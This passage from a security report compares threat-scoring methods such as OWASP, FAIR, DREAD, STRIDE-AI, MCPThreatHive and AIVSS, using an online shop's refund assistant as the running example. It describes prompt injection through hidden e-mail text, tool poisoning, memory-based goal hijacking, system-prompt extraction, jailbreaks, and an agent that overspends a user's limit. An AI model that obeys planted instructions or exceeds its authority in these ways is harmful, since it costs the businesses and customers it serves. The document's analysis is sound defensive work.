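|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Skill, motive, opportunity, size of group | Motive: little or no reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 |
| Vulnerability | Ease of discovery, ease of exploit, awareness, intrusion detection | Awareness: unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public knowledge 9 |
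| Technical impact | Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability | Accountability: fully traceable 1, possibly traceable 7, anonymous 9 |
| Business impact | Financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance, privacy violation | Financial damage: less than the cost of a fix 1, minor effect on profit 3, significant effect 7, bankruptcy 9 |

The average of the first eight scores is the likelihood. The impact is the average of the four business scores or, if the tester lacks that information, of the four technical ones. An average below 3 is low, one from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and anything higher is high. The tester then looks up the overall rating:

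| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP improves on DREAD by asking about the business. It also keeps likelihood and impact apart until the last step, but it averages the scores within each, so low scores can offset a high one. Suppose criminals could change the bank details in the shop's payment system and steal enough to bankrupt the shop. Financial damage scores 9. If the theft does minimal damage to the shop's reputation, breaks only minor rules and exposes one person's data, the other impact scores are 1, 2 and 3. The average is 3.75, or medium. A threat that could close the company therefore can't be rated critical, and it rates low overall if its likelihood is low.

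Discoverability causes the same trouble as it does in DREAD. If somebody publishes a previously unknown flaw, its awareness score rises from 1 to 9, and its ease of discovery might go from "difficult" (3) to "easy" (7). Together these changes add 1.5 points to the likelihood, enough to move a medium likelihood of 4.5 or more to high.

The definitions don't prevent guesswork either. In OWASP's worked example, seven of the sixteen scores are not among the available options. For instance, the tester gives motive a 2, although the choices are 1, 4 and 9.

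OWASP's page now opens with a disclaimer about a long dispute over the attacker skill factor. The scale gives 1 to attackers with no technical skills and 9 to experts at breaking into systems. This makes sense as a measure of how capable the likely attackers are, but it is backwards if the question is how much skill the attack takes, because an attack that anyone can carry out should be more likely. Going from one end of the scale to the other changes the likelihood score by a full point. OWASP refuses further edits to this factor and refers readers to other methods it describes as more mature or better established.

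OWASP suggests improving the ratings by comparing them with those of a team of experts and adjusting the scores until they match. This could make the method more consistent, but it would also reproduce any mistakes the experts share.

### FAIR: how often and how much

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method of estimating losses in money. Jones developed it in the early 2000s, according to Tucker in *Expanding the FAIR Vision*. The FAIR Institute and The Open Group, a standards body, now publish versions with the same basic structure.

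The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) divides risk into how often a loss happens and how big it is:

Loss event frequency = Frequency of attempts × Chance that an attempt succeeds

Loss magnitude = Primary loss + Secondary loss

Primary loss comes directly from the event and includes the cost of investigating it. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a regulator's fine or customers leaving.

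The team estimates each part as a range that it is 90% sure contains the true value. For account takeover at the shop, it might put the chance that criminals try a campaign this year at 50% to 90%, and the chance that it succeeds at 20% to 60%. A successful campaign might cost the shop between $100,000 and $2.5 million. Multiplying the midpoints of the first two ranges gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, the same yearly likelihood as in the shop's attack tree.

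A computer then simulates the year many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks a value from each of the first two ranges and uses them to determine whether a successful campaign occurs. If it does, the run also picks a loss. Large losses are rarer than small ones, so the losses here follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail. In 10,000 simulated years, the results would be roughly as follows:

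| Loss greater than | Simulated years | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2,800 | 28% |
| $200,000 | 2,310 | 23% |
| $1 million | 670 | 6.7% |
| $2.5 million | 140 | 1.4% |

This is the curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted in place of a single number. A shop with $200,000 in the bank can see that it has a 23% chance of losing more than that. The average loss is about $226,000 a year, compared with $140,000 when the team assumed that every campaign would cost $500,000. Half of the simulated campaigns cost less than $500,000, but the rare expensive ones raise the average.

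FAIR avoids the main mathematical faults of DREAD because it uses probabilities and money throughout. It also handles countermeasures more sensibly than PASTA's residual-risk formula. The team re-estimates the part of the model that a countermeasure changes, then reruns the simulation.

FAIR's results still depend on estimates, some of which are very hard to make. If a team can't directly estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, it can compare the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences, both as percentiles of all attackers. The FAIR Institute gives example ranges of 50 to 75 for capability and 70 to 90 for strength. If every value in each range is equally likely, attackers succeed 2.5% of the time. Moving the capability range up by ten points, to between 60 and 85, raises this to 22.5%. Few teams could say which range is right, so at this level FAIR has much the same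 problem as a DREAD score for exploitability. The Open Group sensibly advises analysts to go into this much detail only when they have better data for it.

The Open Group's model also treats the different kinds of loss as independent, but a breach that brings a large fine probably does more damage to a company's reputation too. A simulation that ignores this will make very large losses look rarer than they are.

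A low result can also be misleading if the risk is low only because few people attempt the attack and no control would stop them. The Open Group calls such a risk "unstable". The shop's support tool is an example, since one stolen login would be enough for an attack. Analysts are supposed to report this instability alongside the figures.

### Can people learn to estimate well?

FAIR depends on people giving ranges that are neither too narrow nor too wide. Someone is well calibrated if about nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the true value. The Open Group teaches people to start with an absurdly wide range, such as 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and narrow it step by step.

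The estimator then imagines choosing between two bets, an exercise that The Open Group takes from Hubbard. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An estimator who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it, while one who prefers to bet on the range can narrow it. The range is right when the two bets seem equally good.

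The Open Group says that people can learn calibration, but it gives no test results. Published tests of trained estimators on real security losses are hard to find. Even if training works for estimating wingspans, it may not work for estimating losses from cyberattacks, because a trainee can look up a wingspan immediately but might wait years to learn whether an estimate of a rare loss was accurate.

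A company can run a more relevant test with quantities it will soon know, such as next month's failed logins or the hours needed to restore a backup. If an employee gives twenty ranges, each with 90% confidence, about eighteen should contain the answer. A well-calibrated person would get fifteen or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to widen the ranges. The test would catch serious overconfidence, but it wouldn't prove that the same person can estimate the cost of a major breach.

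### Fixing cheap threats without ranking them

Shostack complains on the Shostack + Friends Blog that DREAD leaves out how much work a fix takes. This suggests a simpler approach, in which a team can make a fix that takes minutes without discussing how bad the threat is.

If four people spend five minutes rating each of 40 threats, they use more than 13 hours of working time in total. If 12 of those threats would take an hour each to fix, the team could fix them in less time than it would take to rate all 40, and then rank only the other 28.

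The reply is that many organisations have far too many flaws for this. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* says that software makers have to prioritise because they don't have the resources to patch every known flaw. A company with 5,000 known flaws that each take half an hour to fix would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's time. If it started with the easiest, the last flaw it fixed might be one that criminals were already using.

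Shostack's approach therefore suits a design review better than a large backlog, because a review usually produces a short list and changing a diagram takes less work than changing a finished product. A company with a backlog could first deal with the flaws that attackers are using, however much work that takes, then do the quick fixes, and then rank the rest.

The bug bar, SSVC and OWASP's ratings all leave out the effort a fix takes. SSVC's designers considered a question about the cost of developing a fix but dropped it early, along with others they found too vague or outside the scope of the decision. FAIR lets a team compare the price of a countermeasure with the loss it prevents, but building a simulation to justify a ten-minute fix would waste time.

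## Finding and ranking threats to AI systems

Threats to AI systems are easy to overlook because language models can fail in ways that ordinary software doesn't. Newer methods help teams find these threats, and some include their own scoring systems.

Suppose the online shop adds a language-model assistant that reads customers' e-mails, looks up the shop's policies in a knowledge base and issues refunds. A customer who has received a $90 jacket writes to complain about the fit. At the bottom of the e-mail, in white text on a white background, the customer adds that a manager has approved a full refund and that no return is needed. If the assistant acts on this text, the customer gets the $90 back and keeps the jacket.

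This attack is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Researchers call it indirect when the text is in something the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, rather than in a request typed to it.

### STRIDE and its adaptation to AI

The e-mail comes from a real customer and arrives as written, so an engineer who applied plain STRIDE to the shop's data flow diagram would find neither spoofing (a forged sender's address) nor tampering (a message changed on its way). Checking data at the trust boundary doesn't help much either, because a request for a refund is ordinary English, which the assistant has to act on to do its job.

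*MCPThreatHive* similarly criticises STRIDE for describing systems that behave predictably and not naturally covering attacks on a model's reasoning. Yet the platform files all 38 threats in its catalogue under STRIDE's six categories. These threats therefore fit STRIDE's categories, but STRIDE lacks questions that would lead an engineer to think of them.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, supply such questions by giving each category a meaning specific to AI:

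| STRIDE category | Meaning for AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A website offers free access to a well-known model and records the code that users paste in |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | An attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | Somebody turns off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful answer |
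| Information disclosure | Recovering training data from a model | An attacker queries a medical model until it reveals patient data |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Specially made inputs use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing safety training | A role-play prompt gets a model to produce forbidden content |

These meanings are narrower than the originals, so a team should ask both sets of questions. For example, the shop's assistant could leak data by quoting one customer's order to another, even if nobody recovers its training data. Ordinary software flaws can also leak data. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM in the Middle* that ChatGPT once leaked users' names, e-mail addresses and payment addresses because of a problem in open-source software it relied on.

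People also disagree about which category prompt injection belongs to. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz treat it as elevation of privilege, while *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* lists it under tampering. The category doesn't affect a DREAD score, but someone using a bug bar chooses the category first, so the same attack could get two different severities.

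### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE ATLAS is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that PASTA teams use. An engineer using STRIDE asks whether tampering is possible, and ATLAS describes ways to do it. However, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that ATLAS has no steps for carrying out an assessment.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates some of those steps. The user draws the system with 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data or a model. The tool then looks up threats to each asset in ATLAS and in catalogues from OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency. For example, it can suggest data poisoning if the training data comes from an untrusted source. The user still has to discard the suggestions that don't apply, and the tool can't suggest threats to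 an asset that the user forgot to draw.

OWASP's list of the ten main risks to applications that use language models is shorter. The third edition came out on 4 August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Excessive agency, meaning that a model can do more than its job requires
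4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. Misinformation
8. Exposure of hidden context, such as the operator's standing instructions to the model
9. Weaknesses in the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching
10. Improper handling of the model's output

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that excessive agency rose to third place as applications gave models more tools. The shop's assistant has this weakness if it can refund any amount even though most complaints are about orders under $50.

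OWASP ranks the risks mainly by a vote among practitioners. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says the new edition also draws on thousands of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that this was OWASP's first analysis of such incidents and that the results did not always match the vote. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded cases. Attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them. Either way, first place on the list is not a reliable estimate of likelihood.

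The list also mixes threats such as prompt injection, weaknesses such as excessive agency and harms such as misinformation. The fraudulent refund involves both prompt injection and excessive agency, so a team that scored all ten entries separately would count it twice. The list is more useful for raising questions about a system than for rating threats.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list of threats to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. One threat is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, sometimes gradually. In OWASP's example, an attacker feeds harmless-looking instructions into a marketing agent's long-term memory over several weeks, until the agent publishes an article with links to the attacker's websites. None of these messages would look alarming by itself on a data flow diagram.

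### MAESTRO and threats between agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes MAESTRO, which divides an AI agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team using it looks for threats in each layer and for ways that a problem in one layer could spread to another.

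*Beyond the Mandate* compares MAESTRO with STRIDE on a protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. The researchers found 48 threats with MAESTRO. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model applies STRIDE, once on each of five versions of the system. Its output fully covered 19 of the 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Two outside annotators settled one disagreement and judged all 16 to be valid threats that the other threats did not already cover.

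STRIDE-GPT missed only one of nine threats that involved false authority but four of seven that involved accountability, surprisingly, since STRIDE has a category for repudiation. The comparison favours MAESTRO because the researchers used its list of threats as the answer key. Still, all 124 threat scenarios that STRIDE-GPT produced matched threats on that list. More runs might have found others, and a human team might have done better or worse.

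One attack in the study shows why interactions between agents matter. A user wants a camera for no more than $50. One of the shopping system's agents should object to any higher limit, but a recent change to its instructions has made it accept plausible excuses. The merchant writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and a software tool turns the merchant's quote into a payment limit of $80. The agent accepts the excuse, the user approves the limit without noticing that it exceeds $50, and the merchant charges $80. The attack needs all three weaknesses, so a team that rated each one separately could underestimate them all.

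### Where the methods enter PASTA

PASTA has no stage specifically for AI, but each of these methods fits into an existing one. The table below shows where each fits most naturally, with a question an analyst using it might ask about the refund assistant.

| Method | Question for the shop | PASTA stage |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE adapted to AI | Who can change the articles in the knowledge base? | 4, threat analysis |
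| MITRE ATLAS | How could somebody hide an instruction in an e-mail? | 4, and 6 for the branches of the attack tree |
| OWASP's language model list | Can the assistant refund more than it needs to? | 4 for threats, 5 for weaknesses |
| OWASP's agent list | Could one e-mail change how the assistant treats later customers? | 4 |
| MAESTRO | Which other systems act on what the assistant tells them? | 3 for the layers, 4 for the threats |

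In stage 6, the shop's penetration tester can send the assistant e-mails with hidden instructions and count how many refunds it issues. The test takes little effort to repeat, and the tester needs to repeat it because a language model may follow an instruction once and not the next time.

### Ranking three threats to the refund assistant

Suppose the shop's team has found three threats. The first is the injected refund instruction. The second is that an attacker could get into the knowledge base and change an article, so that the assistant sends customers with payment problems to a fake page that steals their card details. The third is that a customer could persuade the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the shop's standing instructions to it, which contain only the shop's opening hours and advice on tone.

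The team scores the threats with the original version of DREAD. All the figures are invented.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected refund instructions | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Poisoned knowledge base | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Disclosure of a harmless system prompt | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8.0 |

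The harmless disclosure of the system prompt ranks first. It is easy to find, easy to carry out and works nearly every time, and these high scores offset the lack of damage in the average, as they did for LeBlanc's pop-ups. Leaving out discoverability doesn't help much, because the system prompt still ranks first with an average of 7.5, ahead of the knowledge base at 7.0 and the refunds at 6.25.

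The 10 for affected users is also questionable. Every customer uses an assistant with the same system prompt, but revealing the prompt harms none of them. A stricter scorer would rate affected users at 1, which would lower the disclosure's average to 6.2, the same as the average for the theft of customers' card details.

The team then estimates the business loss. It expects a successful refund fraud to involve about 1,500 refunds of $100 before somebody checks the accounts. The stolen card details would cost $1 million in compensation, bank charges and lost customers. The disclosure would cost perhaps $1,000 in staff time.

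| Threat | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Rank by loss | Rank by DREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected refund instructions | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisoned knowledge base | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Disclosure of a harmless system prompt | 90% | $1,000 | $900 | 3 | 1 |

The disclosure is fairly certain to rank last, because it would have to cost more than $55,000 to rank above the poisoned knowledge base. The order of the other two threats is much less certain. If the likelihood of poisoning were 10% instead of 5%, its expected loss would be $100,000 and it would rank first. Even at 5%, a shop with $200,000 in the bank should probably deal with poisoning first, because it could survive the refund fraud but not a $1 million loss.

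The disclosure is harmless only because of what this system prompt contains. If the prompt included an instruction to refund anything under $50 without asking for a photo, a fraudster who read it would know to claim $49. In that case, the team should add the disclosure to the attack tree for refund fraud, because it would make a costly attack more likely.

ThreatFinderAI can also simulate losses, much as FAIR does, which would give more information. But the figure it labels "expected loss" is the median, the value that half of the results fall below. An attack with a 5% yearly likelihood causes no loss in about 95% of simulated years, so the median and even the tool's pessimistic figure, the 80th percentile, would be zero. The shop would have to look at the tool's curve of possible losses to see the danger from the poisoned knowledge base.

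### DREAD scores for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. A server sends the model plain-language descriptions of its tools, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in these descriptions, which is called tool poisoning.

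In the March 2026 study of MCP, researchers at the New York Institute of Technology used STRIDE to identify 57 threats, then scored each with DREAD. They added the five scores to get a total out of 50, with the same bands as EC-Council. These are five of the results:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
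| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | Critical |
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 | Critical |
| Intercepted or altered server traffic | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 39.5 | Critical |
| Excessive agency | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 22.5 | Medium |
| Exposed configuration files | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Low |

Of the 57 threats, 8 are critical, 33 high, 13 medium and 3 low, so more than half share one rating. The total for server traffic falls in the gap between EC-Council's high and critical bands, and the researchers rated it critical without giving a rule for such cases.

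The score for exposed configuration files is hard to defend. The researchers describe files containing access keys and passwords that anyone can find on web servers or in public code repositories. An attacker who finds a working key can use it immediately. Yet the threat gets 0 for damage, affected users and discoverability.

The damage scale gives 5 for "information disclosure", 8 for the compromise of individuals' non-sensitive data and 10 for destroying data or making a system unavailable. It has no level for the theft of money or sensitive data, so somebody using it to rate the fraudulent refunds would have to guess.

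Excessive agency fits DREAD badly because it isn't an attack. The researchers scored its reproducibility as 0, which means difficult or impossible to repeat, but an assistant with too much power has that power all the time. They took the entry from an early edition of OWASP's list, which still included model theft. OWASP's voters later ranked excessive agency third.

The researchers based the scores on their own understanding and on a published list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities. Their tests of seven applications that connect to MCP servers are better evidence for prioritizing tool poisoning. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for malicious content before passing them to the model.

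### MCPThreatHive's weights and multipliers

MCPThreatHive, the platform that collects threats to MCP, calculates a base score between 0 and 1:

R = 0.35 × (L / 7) + 0.30 × S + 0.20 × I + 0.15 × D

L is the severity of the impact on a seven-level scale, and S is the proportion of attacks that succeed. I measures how long the effect lasts, from 0.5 for a passing effect to 1 for a long-term one. D measures how easy the attack is, from 0.33 if only an insider could carry it out to 1 if it is trivial.

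The platform then multiplies the base score by 1.20 if the attack targets the model's reasoning, by 1.15 if it chains several tools, and by 1.10 if it is hard to observe while it happens. It converts the result to a scale of 0 to 10 and caps it at 10.

For a direct prompt injection, the developers use a severity of 6, a success rate of 0.85, an effect that lasts for one session (0.75) and trivial difficulty (1):

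R = 0.300 + 0.255 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.855

Final score = 0.855 × 1.20 × 10 = 10.26, reduced to 10.0

The limit of 10 causes ties at the top of the list, where the order matters most. With the first multiplier alone, every threat with a base score above about 0.83 gets exactly 10. If all three apply and multiply together, they raise the score by a factor of 1.518, and every threat with a base score above about 0.66 gets 10. A team could avoid these ties by sorting threats by their uncapped scores.

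The weighted sum also repeats the main fault of DREAD's average. The base score is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.70 for a nuisance that has the lowest severity but always works, lasts a long time and is trivial to carry out. It is about 0.61 for a catastrophe that has the highest severity but works one time in five, lasts for a session and needs an insider. If both target the model's reasoning, the nuisance gets 8.4 and the catastrophe 7.3.

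If all three multipliers apply, the nuisance's score reaches 10. As a partial safeguard, the platform instructs the language model that classifies threats to use the label "critical" only for attacks that run code remotely, steal data or compromise a critical asset. The nuisance would not qualify for the label but would still score 10. Organisations can change the weights or replace the formula.

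### Likelihood times impact in STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means the attack takes significant resources and has no public tools, and a 5 means automated tools let almost anyone do it. An impact of 5 covers catastrophes such as a leak of personal data. Threats that score 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

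This scale ranks the shop's threats more sensibly than DREAD does. The refund instructions might score 4 × 3 = 12 (high), the poisoned knowledge base 2 × 5 = 10 (medium) and the harmless disclosure 5 × 1 = 5 (low), which is also their order by business loss.

The scale works much worse for rare catastrophes. If the team decided that poisoning the knowledge base would take significant resources, it would give the attack a likelihood of 1. An attack that could bankrupt the shop would then score 1 × 5 = 5, which rates as low and ties with the harmless disclosure. Any attack with a likelihood of 1 rates as low on this scale, whatever its impact. Koch and colleagues' exception for top scores would prevent this.

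Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a chatbot much like the shop's assistant. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. They tried each of 50 malicious prompts three times, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. In one case, an e-mail made the chatbot print a list of passwords and claim to have given an angry customer administrator privileges. They rated the threat 4 × 5 = 20, or critical.

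They then removed formatting from incoming documents and placed each e-mail between markers that identified it as a customer's text. The success rate fell to 15%, and they lowered the likelihood to 2, which gave a score of 10 and a rating of medium. A likelihood of 2 may be too low, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 15% of the time independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. An attacker who can send ten e-mails therefore regains roughly the chance of success they had before these changes. Attempts with similar wording may well succeed or fail together, which would make ten e-mails less effective, but the shop should still limit how many attempts a customer gets.

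Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they tested only one system and that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. They plan a study with several assessors.

### OWASP's scores for agents

OWASP has also developed AIVSS, a scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it because an agent can make the flaw more dangerous. For example, SQL injection in a reporting tool may expose a database, but an agent with the same flaw might also read the data and e-mail it to a competitor.

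The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, which include the agent's autonomy, its access to tools, its long-term memory and how hard its decisions are to trace. The formulas are:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (Total of the ten factors / 10) × Threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × Mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP works through ten examples, all with a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation:

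| Example | CVSS | Total of factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an agent that directs others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Impersonation with a deepfake | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Shutting off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
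| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Gradual change of goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. Using a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive scores slightly higher than shutting off a city's water supply. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal and tells users to treat all scores within a band as equal, which leaves the examples in two groups.

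The formula makes this crowding hard to avoid. For a flaw with a factor total of 8 and a working demonstration, the uplift covers 77.6% of the distance between the CVSS score and 10:

AIVSS = 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS

Without mitigation, every such flaw is at least high, and any with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more is critical. If defences are assessed as strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67. This lowers the maximum from 10 to 6.7, so a flaw with strong defences can never rate above medium, however bad the attack would be. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

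Scores from different versions of AIVSS aren't comparable. *Beyond the Mandate* uses version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor total before applying the multipliers. One payment threat, in which an attacker plants misleading text before the user approves a purchase, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5. Its AIVSS score was 7.2, so the agent's features lowered its score. With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give it 9.4 and move it from high to critical.

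OWASP's own lists also conflict. The AIVSS document uses expert judgment to rank ten risks from most to least severe, and it puts manipulation of an agent's goals last. OWASP's separate list for agents puts goal hijacking first. This may be partly because the AIVSS example is mild. The assistant in it only gives inaccurate answers, whereas the same attack on an assistant that issues refunds would cost money.

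The factors may be more useful than the final score. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of focusing on the technical flaw. The shop could require a person's approval for any refund over $50 and limit the total the assistant can pay out in a day. These restrictions would cap the loss from injected instructions even if attackers kept finding new ones that worked.

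## How well the ratings separate attacks on language models

A team that works through the catalogues of AI threats can have dozens of attacks to rank. Two groups of researchers have used DREAD to score long lists of attacks on language models, and both gave most of the attacks similar scores.

### Fifty-six attacks and four schemes

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan took 56 attacks from research papers, eight in each of seven classes:

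- **White-box jailbreaks** use knowledge of a model's internal workings to get past its safety rules.
- **Black-box jailbreaks** do the same with nothing but prompts and replies.
- **Prompt injections** include attacks like the hidden refund instruction.
- **Evasion attacks** change a few letters or words so that a model misjudges a text.
- **Model extraction** recovers training data or copies a model's abilities by querying it.
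- **Model inference** reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.
- **Poisoning** corrupts what a model learns from or plants a hidden trigger.

Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) scored every attack with DREAD, CVSS, OWASP's risk rating and the SSVC tree for software suppliers. The two researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and questioned answers they thought were mistaken. They then averaged the three models' scores for each factor and rounded to the nearest whole number. Counting the published results gives these totals:

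| Scheme | Ratings of the 56 attacks |
|---|---|
| DREAD | 34 high, 22 medium |
| CVSS 3.1 | 2 critical, 32 high, 22 medium |
| OWASP risk rating | 14 critical, 29 high, 13 medium |
| SSVC | 47 immediate, 8 scheduled, 1 defer |

The DREAD averages range only from 5.6 to 8.0, and eight attacks tie at 7.4. Damage scores are mostly between 7 and 9, and discoverability scores are usually 5 or 6. The eight prompt injections score from 6.2 to 8.0, while the averages for the seven classes are all within half a point of each other.

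CVSS scores vary more, from 5.3 to 9.3, although some of the CVSS questions hardly distinguish the attacks. For example, the attack vector is "network" for 55 of the 56. SSVC would help least in deciding which attacks to address first, because 47 of them get the same rating, which is that the supplier should act immediately.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured how much each factor varied within each class. They concluded that four of DREAD's five factors are unsuitable for ranking these attacks, that the fifth, reproducibility, is only sometimes useful, and that language models need new metrics.

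### A figure that doesn't match the scores

Their measure for DREAD is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They report 21.06% for the reproducibility of prompt injections, the highest figure in their discussion of DREAD. But the eight printed scores are 9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 6, with a mean of 7.875 and a standard deviation of 1.17:

Coefficient of variation = 1.17 / 7.875 = 14.8%

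The same calculation reproduces the reported 17.64% for white-box jailbreaks, so a different formula doesn't explain the gap. The variation for prompt injections is 14.8%, which is lower than for white-box jailbreaks and only slightly higher than the 13.3% for poisoning attacks. The printed scores therefore don't support treating reproducibility as especially informative for prompt injections.

The coefficient of variation is also a poor choice for DREAD scores because it depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every score would drop by one and the coefficient for prompt injections would rise to 17.0%, although the differences between the attacks' scores would not change. In Stevens's terms, the coefficient requires a ratio scale, which DREAD doesn't have.

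### Whether low variation makes a factor unsuitable

A scheme that gave each attack a random whole number from 1 to 10 would have a coefficient of variation of about 52%, far higher than that of any DREAD factor in the study. Variation is therefore useful only if it reflects real differences between the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan couldn't test whether it did, because they had no independent measure of how dangerous each attack was.

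The scores may be close together because the attacks are about equally dangerous. Researchers seldom publish an attack that doesn't work, and the study favoured recent or practically demonstrated ones, which probably excluded most attacks that would have scored low on reproducibility or exploitability. A fair test would also include ordinary software flaws scored in the same way. If the DREAD scores for those flaws were just as close together, the problem would be DREAD itself and not its use on language models.

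A factor that has the same value for every attack on this list can still be useful on a longer one. A rating of "Network" doesn't help a team choose between two jailbreaks, but it does separate both from an attack that requires stealing a laptop. The CVSS ratings also give all eight extraction attacks a high impact on confidentiality and all eight evasion attacks none. This clearly separates the two classes, but the researchers look at variation within each class, where it is zero.

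The study also scored attack techniques without specifying what the attacked model is used for, whereas DREAD is meant for threats to a particular system. A prompt injection could cost the online shop $150,000 if its assistant issues refunds, but almost nothing if the assistant only tells customers the opening hours. Without a specified deployment, a rater has to imagine a typical one, which will tend to produce typical damage.

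Averaging the models' scores hides further differences. For white-box jailbreaks, the individual models' DREAD scores range from 5.0 to 8.0, while the combined scores range from 5.8 to 7.8. In CVSS, GPT-4o rated the confidentiality impact of all eight jailbreaks as high, and the other two models rated it as none. The combined rating for all eight is "low", which none of the models gave.

At least one of the reviewers' corrections probably also reduced the variation. GPT-4o first gave a discoverability score of 8 to an attack that adds a specially computed string to a prompt, because researchers already knew about it. The reviewers told the model it had misunderstood the factor, and it lowered the score to 5. But the 2003 Microsoft guide gives the highest rating to any attack explained in published information. By that definition, GPT-4o was right the first time, and all 56 attacks should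 score high because they all come from published papers.

The practical complaint still holds despite these objections, because a team that gave these scores to its own list would have 34 threats rated high and little idea which to address first. But the remedy may be to describe the system before scoring, which takes much less work than inventing a new metric.

### Fifty attacks on language models in education

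*Securing Educational LLMs*, by Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), does specify a setting, though a broad one. Security and education specialists on the team scored 50 attacks on the language models that schools and universities use for teaching, marking and administration. They used steps of 2.5 and defined most of them. Three of the five scales are shown here in shortened form:

| Score | Damage | Reproducibility | Affected users |
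|---|---|---|---|
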